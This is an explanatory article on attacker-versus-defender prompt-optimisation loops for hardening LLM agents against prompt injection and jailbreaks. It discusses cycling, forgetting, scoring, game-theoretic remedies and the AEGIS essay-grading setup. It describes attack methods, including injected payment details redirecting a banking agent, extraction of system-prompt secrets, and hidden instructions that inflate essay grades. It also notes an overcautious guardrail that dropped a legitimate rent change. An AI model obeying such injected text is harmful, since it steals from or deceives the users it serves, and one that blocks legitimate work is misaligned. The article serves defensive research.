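# Optimising attack and defence prompts against each other: cycling, forgetting and loss of learning signal

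## What an attack and defence prompt loop is, and three ways it can fail

An attack and defence prompt loop is an automated procedure for hardening a system built on a large language model (LLM) against hostile text. An attacker program writes text meant to make the system misbehave, and a defender program writes instructions meant to prevent that. The attacker then rewrites its text to get past the current defence, the defender rewrites its instructions to stop the current attack, and the two steps repeat. Both programs are usually LLMs. Their weights (the numerical parameters set during training) stay fixed, and only the text changes.

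People who attack deployed systems read the refusals and try again, so a defence tuned once against a list of known attacks soon becomes less effective. A loop supplies new attacks for as long as someone pays for the model calls, but its own scores are a poor guide to whether the defence is any better after twenty rounds than after two.

### Agents, injections and jailbreaks

An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a bank account. It reads text from outside, decides on an action and issues a tool call, which ordinary software then executes. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the danger. A user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100 euros, but an attacker with access to the file has added payment details for a different account. The legitimate reason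 to change the amount and the planted reason to change the recipient both reach the agent as text in the same file.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text sits in material that the agent fetches. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the conversation to override the developer's instructions or make the model reveal them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) traces the direct form to a 2022 study by Perez and Ribeiro and the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get content or actions that the model's safety rules forbid. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the main forms: hand-written templates, text found by gradient-based optimisation, repeated rewriting by another LLM, and conversations that work towards the forbidden request over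 several turns.

What counts as a good defence depends on the type of attack. An indirect injection normally occurs while the model is working for an honest user, whose task it should still complete. In a jailbreak, the request itself is the attack, and refusing it outright has no downside.

A defence prompt is the text the defender controls. It may be a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before the conversation), an instruction to a separate model that screens inputs or proposed actions, or a written set of rules. Deep and colleagues tested several common designs on a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt: rules against revealing credentials, tags that mark user input as data, a stated ranking that puts the system prompt above the user, and security rules at both ends of the prompt. An adaptive attacker sending ten attacks a round eventually extracted the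 secrets from all of them. It succeeded at round 49 against the plain rules, 84 against the tags, 247 against the ranking and 277 against the rules at both ends. A filter written in ordinary program code, which blocks any reply containing strings from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that last figure. Most of the team works at Swept AI, whose tools the paper recommends. The leak score searches for the same strings as the filter, so both would miss a secret in disguised spelling. It is easier to accept the result for the prompts, which is that a defence prompt can make an attack take more time and effort but cannot enforce anything.

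### Three ways to improve a prompt with fixed weights

One method uses written criticism to improve a prompt. It runs the prompt on a batch of cases, collects the failures, and asks an LLM what in the prompt caused them. Another LLM call rewrites the prompt to address the criticism, and the method then scores the new candidates and keeps the best. Pryzant and colleagues (2023) called the criticism a "textual gradient", after the mathematical gradient used in training to determine which way to move each weight. The analogy is loose because a written criticism suggests a direction but gives no step size. Nothing guarantees that following the criticism helps, which is why the scoring step matters. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to both sides of a prompt-injection contest.

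Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts instead. The attacker that Deep and colleagues built sends ten attack prompts a round, scores each reply, keeps the top five and has an LLM rewrite them. In each round, some prompts use strategies the attacker has seldom or never tried, drawn from a library of more than 40. In one case, an attack disguised as a coding task scored 0.10 on a leak scale from 0 to 1. A rewrite kept the disguise, added a reason why the real data was necessary, and scored 0.95. The graded scale contributed much to this improvement, because it gave a few hundredths of a point for even a fragment of the system prompt, which let the attacker rank attempts that had all failed to extract a secret.

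The remaining method stores lessons as a library of written skills. FORK is a learned guardrail, a model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. Each of its decision skills states when it applies, when it does not, and whether to approve or reject. Under one skill, the guardrail keeps rejecting an outcome that is proposed again in different words or in pieces, unless the user's current request independently authorises it. After a batch of episodes, one LLM draws lessons from the results and another reconciles them with the existing library.

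Such a library has to shrink as well as grow. *Selm* (2026) reports results on a spreadsheet benchmark with no attacker, where a library of five skills started at 17.5% accuracy on the data used for selection. Adding five more skills left accuracy unchanged. In the next pass, the procedure added two skills and demoted four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Because both changes happened in the same pass, the figures do not isolate the effect of pruning, but they do show that adding skills does not always improve accuracy.

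### One round in order

With the rent payment as the example, a round goes as follows.

1. The attacker plants its text in the landlord's notice.
2. The agent reads the notice and proposes a tool call. The guardrail, following the current defence prompt, allows or blocks it.
3. A judge decides whether the attack achieved its goal. Man and colleagues use a program that inspects the account afterwards, so what the agent claims to have done does not count. Other loops have an LLM read the exchange.
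4. The attacker receives the record and the verdict and rewrites its text. It may go through the earlier steps several times before it settles on a version.
5. The attacker's version now stays fixed. The defender examines the attacks it let through and the honest work it blocked, and rewrites the defence prompt.

Here, a round is one attacker update followed by one defender update, but usage varies. Deep and colleagues call each batch of ten attacks a round, while Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) use the word for a single exchange in *ACEA*, a platform that pits attack tools against defence tools.

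### What the scores measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. It depends heavily on what counts as success and how many tries the attacker gets. Man and colleagues count a harmful goal only if it takes effect in the environment, while Liu and colleagues count an attack that escapes detection. In the main test by Man and colleagues, the attacker gets five attempts per scenario and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The ASR for the same defence could therefore be 20% if measured per attempt or 67% if measured per scenario.

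Judging a defence that detects attacks takes two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that it flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless inputs that it lets pass. A detector that flags everything has a perfect TPR but a TNR of zero. Even when both rates are fairly high, most alarms can be false, because most real traffic is harmless. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train a code reviewer against an attacker that hides security flaws in software. They calculate that with a TPR of 0.84 and a TNR of 0.90, 30.7% of alarms are genuine if one change in twenty contains a flaw, and 7.8% are if one in a hundred does.

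Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system still completes. Man and colleagues measure it with no attacker present, and separately measure utility under attack, the share of legitimate tasks completed while an attacker interferes. In the rent example, a guardrail with a fixed refusal message stopped the theft in all five attempts, but each time the agent also gave up on the rent increase that the user had asked for. Rewarding the defender only for low ASR encourages this behaviour. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore mixes harmless requests into every batch the defender trains on and rewards it for handling them properly.

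### Why a falling attack success rate proves little

The number that a loop produces most readily is the ASR of the newest attacker against the newest defender. Write S(a, d) for the success rate of attacker version a against defender version d. Between one round and the next, the change in that number splits into two parts:

S(a₂, d₂) − S(a₁, d₁) = [S(a₁, d₂) − S(a₁, d₁)] + [S(a₂, d₂) − S(a₁, d₂)]

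The first bracket is the change in ASR from updating the defender with the attacker held fixed, and the second is the change from updating the attacker with the defender held fixed. Suppose the ASR falls from 40% to 20%. If the old attacker still succeeds 40% of the time against the new defence, the defender has not improved against that attacker, and the whole drop comes from the attacker getting worse.

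Gains by the attacker and defender can also offset each other in the success rate. In the training run of Man and colleagues, an attacker achieved 37.5% of its goals against the current guardrail. The same attacker achieved 31.2% against the next guardrail, and the next attacker brought the rate back up to 35.9%. Comparing only the newest pairs shows a drop of 1.6 points, about one of the 65 tasks in the training set, even though the defender had gained 6.3 points and the attacker 4.7. Measuring these gains separately takes one extra match, between the old attacker and the new defender. Playing every saved attacker against every saved defender gives a full cross-play table.

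Pahwa and colleagues found that their reviewer's reward kept rising when the attacker stopped improving, so they measured progress against an outside attacker and earlier opponents instead of relying on that reward.

The target model, which the defence protects, may also refuse an attack by itself. Shen and colleagues ran a deliberately minimal defence for thirty exchanges, and no attack succeeded. The target model refused all thirty attacks itself, and the defence blocked none.

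### Cycling, forgetting and loss of learning signal

A loop is cycling when the two sides return to earlier strategies, so that each beats its latest opponent but neither makes overall progress. Suppose a defence prompt warns mainly against forged payment details, so the attacker switches to splitting a transfer into small, innocent-looking steps. The defender rewrites its prompt to focus on split transfers and cuts the old warning to save space. The attacker then goes back to forged details, which work again, and the defender restores the old warning.

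Forgetting means that a later version does worse against an old opponent than an earlier version did. A defender might condense nine rules into five and lose the one about invoices. If the attacker has switched to calendar invitations and never tries invoices again, the loop's scores will not show the loss.

Yu and colleagues define forgetting formally. They take the attacks that succeeded at some earlier step t₀, replay them at a later step t, and average the change in success rate:

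F(t₀, t) = average of [ASR at t − ASR at t₀]

The defender counts as having forgotten if F exceeds a chosen tolerance. The choice of starting point makes this a lenient test. For example, an attack might succeed 80% of the time at round 2, 10% at round 5 after the defender has learned to stop it, and 80% again at round 9. Measured from round 2, F is zero, even though the defender has lost everything it learned. Comparing round 9 with the best earlier version, from round 5, shows the 70-point loss.

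Loss of learning signal means that outcomes have become so uniform, or attacks so alike, that a side can no longer learn from a round how to improve. If the defence blocks all ten attacks and each scores zero, the attacker cannot tell which came closest, and the defender has no breach to correct. The attacker learns little more if all ten succeed. A similar loss occurs when the attacker concentrates on a few kinds of attack, which is called narrowing. Even if the success rate looks healthy, the defender keeps meeting the same problem, and differences in wording can make the attacks seem more varied than they are.

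Cycling always involves some forgetting, because an old attack can work again only if the current defence has lost something an earlier one had. Forgetting can happen without cycling, as in the invoice example, where the defender forgot but the attacker never returned to the old attack. A loop can also stall without cycling or forgetting, for instance when the target model refuses everything from the first round, which leaves nothing to forget or return to.

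A stall is easy to mistake for success. In tests by Deep and colleagues, the leak scores of the defences that eventually broke stayed near zero over a long period of probing, then jumped to 0.9 or higher within a single round.

### Prompt loops and weight-training loops

Much of the research on these failures concerns a related procedure, the weight-training loop, in which at least one side learns by changing model weights. Yu and colleagues train both sides this way, with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and shifts the weights towards the better ones. *CoDeL* (2026) trains weights only for the defender, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model, while its attacker searches for better attack text. FORK and AEGIS are prompt loops.

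The three failures are defined the same way for both kinds of loop, but their causes differ, so a measurement from one may not hold for the other. In weight training, an update against new attacks can change the parameters that handled earlier ones. Yu and colleagues compare the result to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. In a prompt loop, a rule stays in the text until an edit removes or weakens it, and anyone can find that edit by comparing two versions of the prompt. An unchanged rule may still lose its effect as the text around it grows, and comparing versions would not reveal that.

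Learning signal also runs out differently in a prompt loop than in weight training. Pahwa and colleagues credit each model with its own reward minus the average reward of its peers on the same task. When all of them fail, the difference is zero and that task does not update the weights. In a prompt loop, ten identical scores still come with ten replies to read, and the wording of a refusal may hint at what triggered it. But an LLM asked for criticism will nearly always produce some, so the loop may well keep editing without evidence.

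The number of updates also differs. Man and colleagues updated each side four times, while Pahwa and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds. Forgetting that builds up over hundreds of small weight changes may not occur in four rewrites of a text, but a single careless rewrite can delete more than any one of those weight changes would.

Few studies directly compare prompt loops with weight training. Pahwa and colleagues did so for code review, replacing weight updates with an evolving skill library on the same base model. On unfamiliar applications, the average of the true positive and true negative rates was 60.5% for the library version and 64.8% for the weight-trained version. They suggest the library version did worse because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and because prompt-level adaptation cannot learn from the program that checks the exploits. The second reason can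 hardly apply to prompt loops in general, since Man and colleagues build their skill library from outcomes checked by such a program.

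## A worked example of a loop that cycles and forgets

The small cross-play table below uses invented numbers to show how a loop can cycle and forget while its scores still look good. Suppose attack A1 plants forged payment details in a file, A2 splits a transfer into small steps, and A3 inserts a fake approval from the user. Defence D1 warns mainly against forged details, D2 against split transfers and D3 against fake approvals. D4 has one general rule, that only the user's own request can authorise a payment. Each entry is the ASR of one attack against one defence.

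| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

D4 does worse than the matching specialist against every attack, but no attack gets past it more than 30% of the time.

### Training against the newest opponent only

In latest-only training, each side optimises only against the opponent's newest version. We start with D1 in place and assume that both sides always find the best reply in the table.

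| Round | Attacker plays | ASR | Defender replies | ASR | A1 against the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | D1 | | 0.1 |
| 1 | A3 | 0.9 | D3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.9 | D2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | A1 | 0.9 | D1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After three rounds the defender returns to D1, and round 4 repeats round 1. Each defender update cuts the ASR from 0.9 to 0.1, so anyone who stops the loop after one would report a final ASR of 0.1. But D1, D2 and D3 each have a worst-case ASR of 0.9, because for each of them some attack in the table succeeds 90% of the time. The 0.9 appears only after the attacker's next update, when it looks as if the attacker has improved.

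The last column shows the forgetting. D1 held A1 to 0.1, but A1's rate rises to 0.5 under D3 and 0.9 under D2, while the defender's own score stays at 0.1. An operator who can run only two rounds would deploy D2 and lose the protection against A1 that the original prompt gave. One extra match in round 2 exposes part of the problem, because the old attack A3 scores 0.5 against the new defence D2, although D3 had held it to 0.1.

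Starting from D4, the good prompt, does not help either. All three attacks score 0.3 against it, so the attacker's choice is arbitrary. If the attacker picks A1, the defender switches to D1, which lowers A1's score to 0.1, and the loop never returns to D4.

### Why the two sides go round

The loop can cycle because the defences have no fixed order from weakest to strongest. D1 stops A1, A1 gets past D2, D2 stops A2, A2 gets past D3, D3 stops A3, and A3 gets past D1. Game theorists call such a relation intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals treat intransitivity as one of the features that separate co-evolution, which scores candidates against each other, from ordinary evolutionary search. A fixed test set gives each candidate a single score, so the candidates can always be ranked.

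Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reduced the problem to three "number games" with no real task behind them. Simple rules are enough to produce a cycle in such a game. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compare only the position where their numbers are closer, with the higher number winning. Then (1, 6) beats (4, 5) on the second number, (4, 5) beats (2, 4) on the second number, and (2, 4) beats (1, 6) on the first.

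Watson and Pollack also found that oscillation can arise without intransitivity, either because a player's results against its current opponents differ from its quality on an outside measure, or because a strategy has several separate dimensions. In the earlier example, the defender drops its invoice rule while the attacker sends only calendar invitations. If the attacker goes back to invoices, the defender may restore that rule and lose its calendar rule in the same way. A prompt with both rules would beat either shorter version, so the prompts can be ranked consistently, but the loop never scores both rules in the same round. A cycle in the logs is therefore weak evidence that no general defence is available.

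### Scoring the defender against stored attacks

The usual remedy is an opponent archive, a store of old versions that the current side can play again. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, used a "hall of fame" that saved good players from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Because playing every opponent takes a lot of computation, they paired it with a method for sampling a strong and varied set.

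Suppose the attacker has played A2 in round 2 and the archive holds A3 and A2. The defender's next move depends on how it combines the scores.

| Selection rule | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack, A2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | D2 |
| Average over A3 and A2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | D2 or D4 |
| Worst case over A3 and A2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | D4 |
| Average over all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | D4 |

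D4 never wins when defences are scored against only the newest attack, whichever attack that is. When they are scored on their average result against two stored attacks, D4 ties with D2, and a tie-break that favours the incumbent or the shorter prompt could pick either. D4 wins on the average only when the archive holds all three attacks. Worst-case selection, which picks the defence with the best result against its most damaging stored attack, picks D4 when the archive holds two.

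With worst-case selection, one inaccurate estimate can decide the outcome. If each entry is estimated from twenty attempts, a true rate of 0.3 will be measured as 0.5 or higher about 5% of the time. The more attacks the archive holds, the more likely it is that at least one of D4's entries will look that bad by chance. An average is less sensitive to these errors, but it lets good results against other attacks offset a severe weakness to one.

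Archives have another drawback. In some later experiments, players that evolved against a hall of fame got steadily better at beating their own ancestors but still lost to players that had evolved without one. A player that beats all its past opponents may still not play well in general, because those opponents may have covered only part of the game.

### If there is no good general prompt

Without D4, every remaining defence has an average of 0.5 over the three attacks and a worst case of 0.9, so even an archive holding every attack in the table gives no reason to choose one defence over another.

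The operator can do better only by mixing defences at random. If the operator picks D1, D2 or D3 with equal probability for each request, every attack succeeds with probability (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5. No other mix has a lower worst case, because an attacker who picks each attack with equal probability succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever the operator does.

This is an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem. It concerns zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let M be the table, x the attacker's probabilities over attacks and y the defender's probabilities over defences. Then

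min over y of (max over x of xᵀMy) = max over x of (min over y of xᵀMy) = v

The left side is the lowest ASR the defender can guarantee, and the right side is the highest the attacker can guarantee. Their common value v is the minimax value of the game, which is 0.5 without D4 and 0.3 with it. When D4 is available, the defender does best by always using it.

Mixing is less attractive in practice than 0.5 suggests, because that figure assumes one attempt per request. An attacker who makes three independent attempts, each against a fresh random defence, has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of at least one success. If the same defence stays in place for all three, the attacker can try A1, A2 and A3 in turn and succeeds 95.5% of the time. D4 alone would limit the chance of success over three attempts to 65.7%.

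An archive therefore helps an operator who deploys a single prompt only if a good general prompt exists and the optimiser can find it. The invented table cannot show whether one exists, but there is encouraging evidence from another contest in which an LLM with fixed weights edits text, where the search did find broadly capable programs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small assembly programs share a computer's memory and each tries to crash the others. They first evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the specialists defeated or tied with 96.3% of those programs, but a typical specialist managed only 27.9% by itself. They then ran a loop in which each new program had to beat its predecessors. Over the rounds, the new programs could defeat or tie with a growing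 share of unseen human programs, and one of the evolved programs reached 84.5%.

The same experiment varied how many past winners each new program had to face. Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever program a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Going from one past winner to ten cut the number of cycles by 77%. Some of that drop follows from the design, because a program that beats all its predecessors cannot complete a cycle with them. More surprisingly, general ability also rose when each program faced only the latest winner (latest-only training). This is possibly because every round's search started from all the previous winners, whatever the number of opponents, so old solutions stayed available to build on even when they were no longer opponents.

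### Fictitious play

Around 1950, George Brown proposed fictitious play, a procedure for computing good mixes that closely resembles a loop with an archive. Each side repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average payoffs converge to the minimax value in any two-player zero-sum game (Roughgarden, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018).

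Her result applies to the mix of all prompts played so far and doesn't guarantee anything about the final prompt. In the table without D4, fictitious play keeps switching among D1, D2 and D3 indefinitely. Their shares of the mix approach one third each, so a prompt drawn at random from the history approaches a worst case of 0.5. The newest prompt still has a worst case of 0.9 at every step, so an operator who deploys it gets none of the benefit. With D4 in the table, the defender comes to choose D4 in nearly every round, so the mix and the newest prompt are mostly the same.

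Convergence may also be slow. Robinson's proof allows the number of steps to grow exponentially with the number of strategies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/√t after t steps. Daskalakis and Pan refuted the general form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In 2018 Roughgarden still listed as an open question whether convergence is fast when players break ties in a natural way.

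Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a three-by-three variant of rock-paper-scissors in which it never settles at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing alone. Ganzfried reproduced this by computer in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022). The players stick with one pair of strategies for a while, then move to the next, and the length of these runs grows exponentially. The averages of past play keep swinging because the latest run always makes up a large share of the history. Ganzfried's remedy is to start from random strategies instead of Shapley's fixed opening.

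A prompt loop is zero-sum if both sides are scored only on the ASR. Most sensible loops also reward the defender for benign utility, which isn't part of the attacker's score, and the consequences depend on how the loop measures it. Utility measured with no attacker present depends only on the defence prompt. Subtracting it from the attacker's score as well makes the two scores sum to zero. This lowers the score of every attack by the same amount, so the attacker's choices and the course of play stay the same, and Robinson's theorem still applies. Utility measured under attack depends on both prompts. For example, an attack that fails to steal money but derails the rent payment lowers the defender's score without raising the attacker's. A loop that rewards the defender for utility under attack generally falls outside the theorem, and Shapley's kind of cycling becomes possible.

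*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists several of the ways later researchers have changed the rule. In anticipatory fictitious play, each side replies to the opponent's history plus the move the opponent would make next. A prompt loop could imitate this by letting the attacker answer a draft defence before the defender commits to it. In the worked example, that would expose D3's weakness to A2 in round 1, before anyone saved D3 as an improvement. It would also require one more attack search for every draft.

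### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play weights every past opponent by how often it appeared, including opponents that no longer matter. The double oracle method calculates the weights instead. It starts with a table of payoffs for a few strategies on each side and solves it for each side's best mix. Each side then searches all its options for the best reply to the opponent's mix. This search is the "oracle", and the method assumes it is perfect. Each side adds its new reply to the table, and the procedure repeats until neither side can find an improvement.

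The example starts with D1 and A3. The defender adds D3, the attacker responds with A2, and the defender adds D2. The table now has three defences and two attacks, and the attacker's best mix is A3 two thirds of the time and A2 one third. D2 and D3 each let about 37% of that mix through, while D4 lets through 30%, so the defender adds D4. The attacker then adds A1. In the next calculation the defender uses only D4, and the procedure stops. Averaging equally over A2 and A3 had left D2 and D4 tied.

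The method had to add all seven prompts before it finished, so it saved no work here. It helps in large games where most strategies never matter. In a finite game it always ends at the minimax value, though in the worst case it must first add every strategy.

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the idea to players that have to learn. Each side trains an approximate best reply to a mix of the opponent's stored versions, adds it to the store and recalculates the mix. Man and colleagues use this calculation to choose which stored attackers and guardrails meet in the next round. Fictitious self-play extends Brown's procedure in the same way, using approximate replies to the opponent's average past behaviour.

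### What a prompt optimiser breaks

These guarantees assume a list of strategies that a procedure can search completely. Prompts of limited length are finite in number, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens. No table can include them all, and a bound that grows exponentially with the number of strategies is useless at that size. Benford and Lehre note that most methods for finding a Nash equilibrium work over the whole set of actions, while co-evolutionary search can handle huge sets but lacks many of the guarantees. They developed a way to prove when a co-evolutionary algorithm is stable, meaning that it reliably keeps an equilibrium once it has found one. Latest-only training is not stable in the worked example, since it abandons D4 as soon as the attacker moves.

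A prompt optimiser also finds only the best of a handful of rewrites, not the best reply overall. Suppose the loop is at D1 with A1 as the current attack, and every small rewrite of A1 also scores about 0.1. A3 would score 0.9, but it uses a different idea, so the attacker never tries it. Because few attacks succeed, the defender keeps D1, and the ASR stays at about 0.1 for as long as the loop runs.

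Ficici and Pollack (1998), in *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning*, called this kind of outcome a mediocre stable state, in which both sides stop improving while still far from good. Unlike in disengagement, neither side gets so far ahead that every match ends the same way. In the logs, a mediocre stable state looks much like a successful defence. Testing against an archive of attacks cannot reveal it if they all came from the same limited search, but an attack from outside the loop might.

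Approximate search also changes what an archive is for. In the worked example, D4 already exists and the archive only helps to select it, but in a real loop a person or an optimiser has to write it. An optimiser shown only failures against fake approvals will tend to propose another warning about fake approvals. Showing it failures against all three attacks may lead it to propose a rule about who can authorise a payment. Whether the LLM writes such a rule or just combines three warnings depends on the model and its instructions, and no convergence theorem covers that step.

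## Setting up the loop and its scoring

Liu and colleagues built AEGIS for a setting in which an LLM grades student essays and some students add hidden instructions asking for full marks. The attack prompt is the text of these hidden instructions. The defence prompt tells a model to check the submission for such text and report whether it is present. The loop uses GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights stay fixed. The design is simple, and most of its choices have an alternative that was used in another loop.

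### What text each side may change

AEGIS inserts each attack both before and after the essay, then puts the defence prompt at the end. The attacker controls the wording of the attack but not its position, and the resulting defence reflects this restriction. The defence prompt from the eighth iteration tells the model to look for instructions "both before and after the student's article", where the loop always puts them, but a real student could hide one in the middle of a paragraph.

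An attacker with more freedom is usually stronger. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that attackers that may rewrite an injection freely over hundreds of queries per task often succeed more than attackers that must pick from a predefined list of rewrite rules. A rule list makes the logs easier to read and the runs cheaper, but the defence may soon run out of new attacks to learn from. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a defence with an empty rule memory faced four fixed attack methods in batches of twenty. After the first batch, the success rates of all four fell to near zero, because one rule covered every prompt built by the same method. The defence could have learned little more from later batches of those attacks.

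Edits to the defence prompt need limits too, since a rewrite can delete the most important rule. Man and colleagues put the rule on who can authorise an action in a base prompt that the loop never edits, and let the loop change only the skill library. This protects the rule from a careless edit, but any mistake in the base prompt stays for the whole run.

The optimised prompt is also tuned to the model used in the loop. With GPT-4.1-mini, the final AEGIS prompt caught 84% of real student attacks. The same prompt caught 98% with Gemini-2.5-flash, 39% with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 15% with GPT-4.1-nano. An operator who switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat the tests, and probably the optimisation.

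### Who moves first, and for how long

AEGIS and FORK both let the attacker move first. A defender that went first would have no failures to correct. But every round then ends just after a defender update, when the ASR is lowest, as in the worked example. Adding one attacker turn at the end gives a higher, more useful ASR.

AEGIS runs for up to eight rounds. In each round, the attacker gets eight rewriting passes against a frozen defence, then the defender gets eight against a frozen attack. Longer turns bring each side closer to the best reply that the convergence theorems assume, but they also give it more chances to fit its prompt to a single opponent.

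Training only one side is the extreme case of a long turn. When Liu and colleagues trained only the defender, against a static set of attacks, it became nearly perfect on those attacks and did worse on new ones. An attacker trained alone also overfitted to the one defence it faced. If turns are very short, though, the attacker's few rewrites may all fail, and the defender then spends its turn on an attack it already stops.

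### How many candidates survive

Each side in AEGIS keeps a pool of its *k* best prompts. In each pass, an LLM rewrites the prompts in the pool, and a new version enters if it scores better than one already there. At the end of the turn, a validation step picks the best prompt for the opponent to face. At the start of its next turn, the side rescores its pool against the opponent's new prompt.

Keeping a pool of prompts takes more compute than keeping one, but it preserves alternatives for when the leading idea stops working, provided the prompts differ. AEGIS starts with four categories of attack and four of defence, but it selects on score alone, so slight variations of one successful attack can fill all *k* places. Reserving a place for the best prompt in each category would be an easy precaution.

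In AEGIS, the defender always trains against one attack, the best one against the current defence. An attack from iteration 2 may stay in the attacker's pool for the whole run, but the defender will train against it again only if it once more becomes the best attack. The pool is therefore not an opponent archive, and AEGIS is an example of latest-only training, which never selected the general defence D4 in the worked example.

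Small validation sets make the choice between defence prompts noisy. Liu and colleagues used 50 GPT-written essays, 40 for training and 10 for validation. Suppose one defence detects 80% of attacks and another detects 85%. If each is tested in ten independent trials, the worse one scores at least as well as the better one about half the time.

### What each side sees

The AEGIS attacker can read the defence, because its feedback quotes the defence prompt along with the attack's score under it, such as a low 0.1. *PIPETTE* also assumes an attacker who knows the defence mechanism. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, since a defence that works only while secret will fail during training rather than after deployment. But an attacker with this much information may win every match, and then the scores no longer distinguish a bad defence from a slightly better one.

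In Man and colleagues' asymmetric setup, the attacker learns only from what a real attacker could observe, including the guardrail's refusal messages, while the guardrail learns from the complete record. When they hid the refusal messages from the attacker during training but let it read them in the later test, the attack success rate was 39.5%, compared with 31.1% for the normal version. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that the attacker used in training should see what a real one will see.

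Blocking an attack can hide how good it was, so Shen and colleagues still run blocked attacks on the target and score the undelivered replies.

### Criticism for several aims, and the feedback buffer

AEGIS improves both attack and defence prompts with textual gradients, the written criticism described earlier. An LLM criticises an attack prompt based on cases with low evasion or little effect on the grade, and a defence prompt based on missed attacks and false alarms. The LLM is also given earlier criticism of the same prompt, stored in the gradient buffer.

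The method produces separate criticism for each measure. A defence prompt might receive one comment about attacks it missed and another about honest essays it flagged, and the editing step has to address both. Without the comment about flagged honest essays, adding more grounds for suspicion would always look like progress.

Liu and colleagues report that removing the buffer slowed improvement and left final performance about 15 to 20% worse. Their pseudocode labels this reuse of old criticism "experience replay", a reinforcement learning term for storing past episodes and training on them again. The AEGIS buffer stores criticism rather than past opponents. It may well reduce forgetting, since a saved comment that the defence overlooks conditional requests may lead the editor to keep a warning about them. But it cannot detect forgetting, because the loop does not rerun old attacks to check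 whether that warning still works, and the defence score does not fall if it has stopped working.

### Scoring an attack

For each attack, AEGIS calculates the relative score change, the share of the available marks that the attack gained:

ΔS = (S_attacked − S_benign) / (S_max − S_benign)

Here S_benign is the grade of the essay without the attack, S_attacked the grade with it, and S_max the highest possible grade. If the essay already has full marks, ΔS is zero. On a ten-point scale, moving from 8 to 9 counts as 1/2, while moving from 1 to 2 counts as 1/9. The attack score combines this with the share of attacks that escape detection:

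S_attack = w₁ · (evasion rate)^p₁ + w₂ · (ΔS)^p₂

Liu and colleagues report the evasion rate as the ASR. They set both weights to 0.5 and both powers to 1, so an undetectable attack with no effect on the grade scores 0.5, as does one that always wins full marks but always gets caught. Against a defence written by people, the attacks at iteration 0 were close to the first kind, with an evasion rate of 0.97 and a relative score change of 0.01, which gives a score of 0.49.

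Multiplying the two terms would have given those attacks about 0.01. The sum has an advantage early on, because improving either part raises the attacker's score, whereas a product stays near zero until both parts work. A reasonable compromise is to guide the rewriting with the sum but count an attempt as a success only when it both escapes detection and raises the grade.

The powers change which improvements count most. With a power of 2, raising the evasion rate from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 before weighting, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. High powers suit refining attacks that already work, but they give a weak attacker little to learn from.

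### The defence that rejects everything

The defence score has the same form, with the TPR and TNR in place of the attacker's two measures:

S_defence = w₃ · TPR^p₃ + w₄ · TNR^p₄

The weights are again 0.5 and the powers 1. If the score contained only the TPR, a prompt that flags every essay would get a perfect 1.0, and no rewrite could replace it. The attacker would then fail whatever it wrote, so the loop would lose its learning signal as well. With both terms, flagging everything scores 0.5, the same as flagging nothing. The starting AEGIS defence scored only slightly higher, at 0.535.

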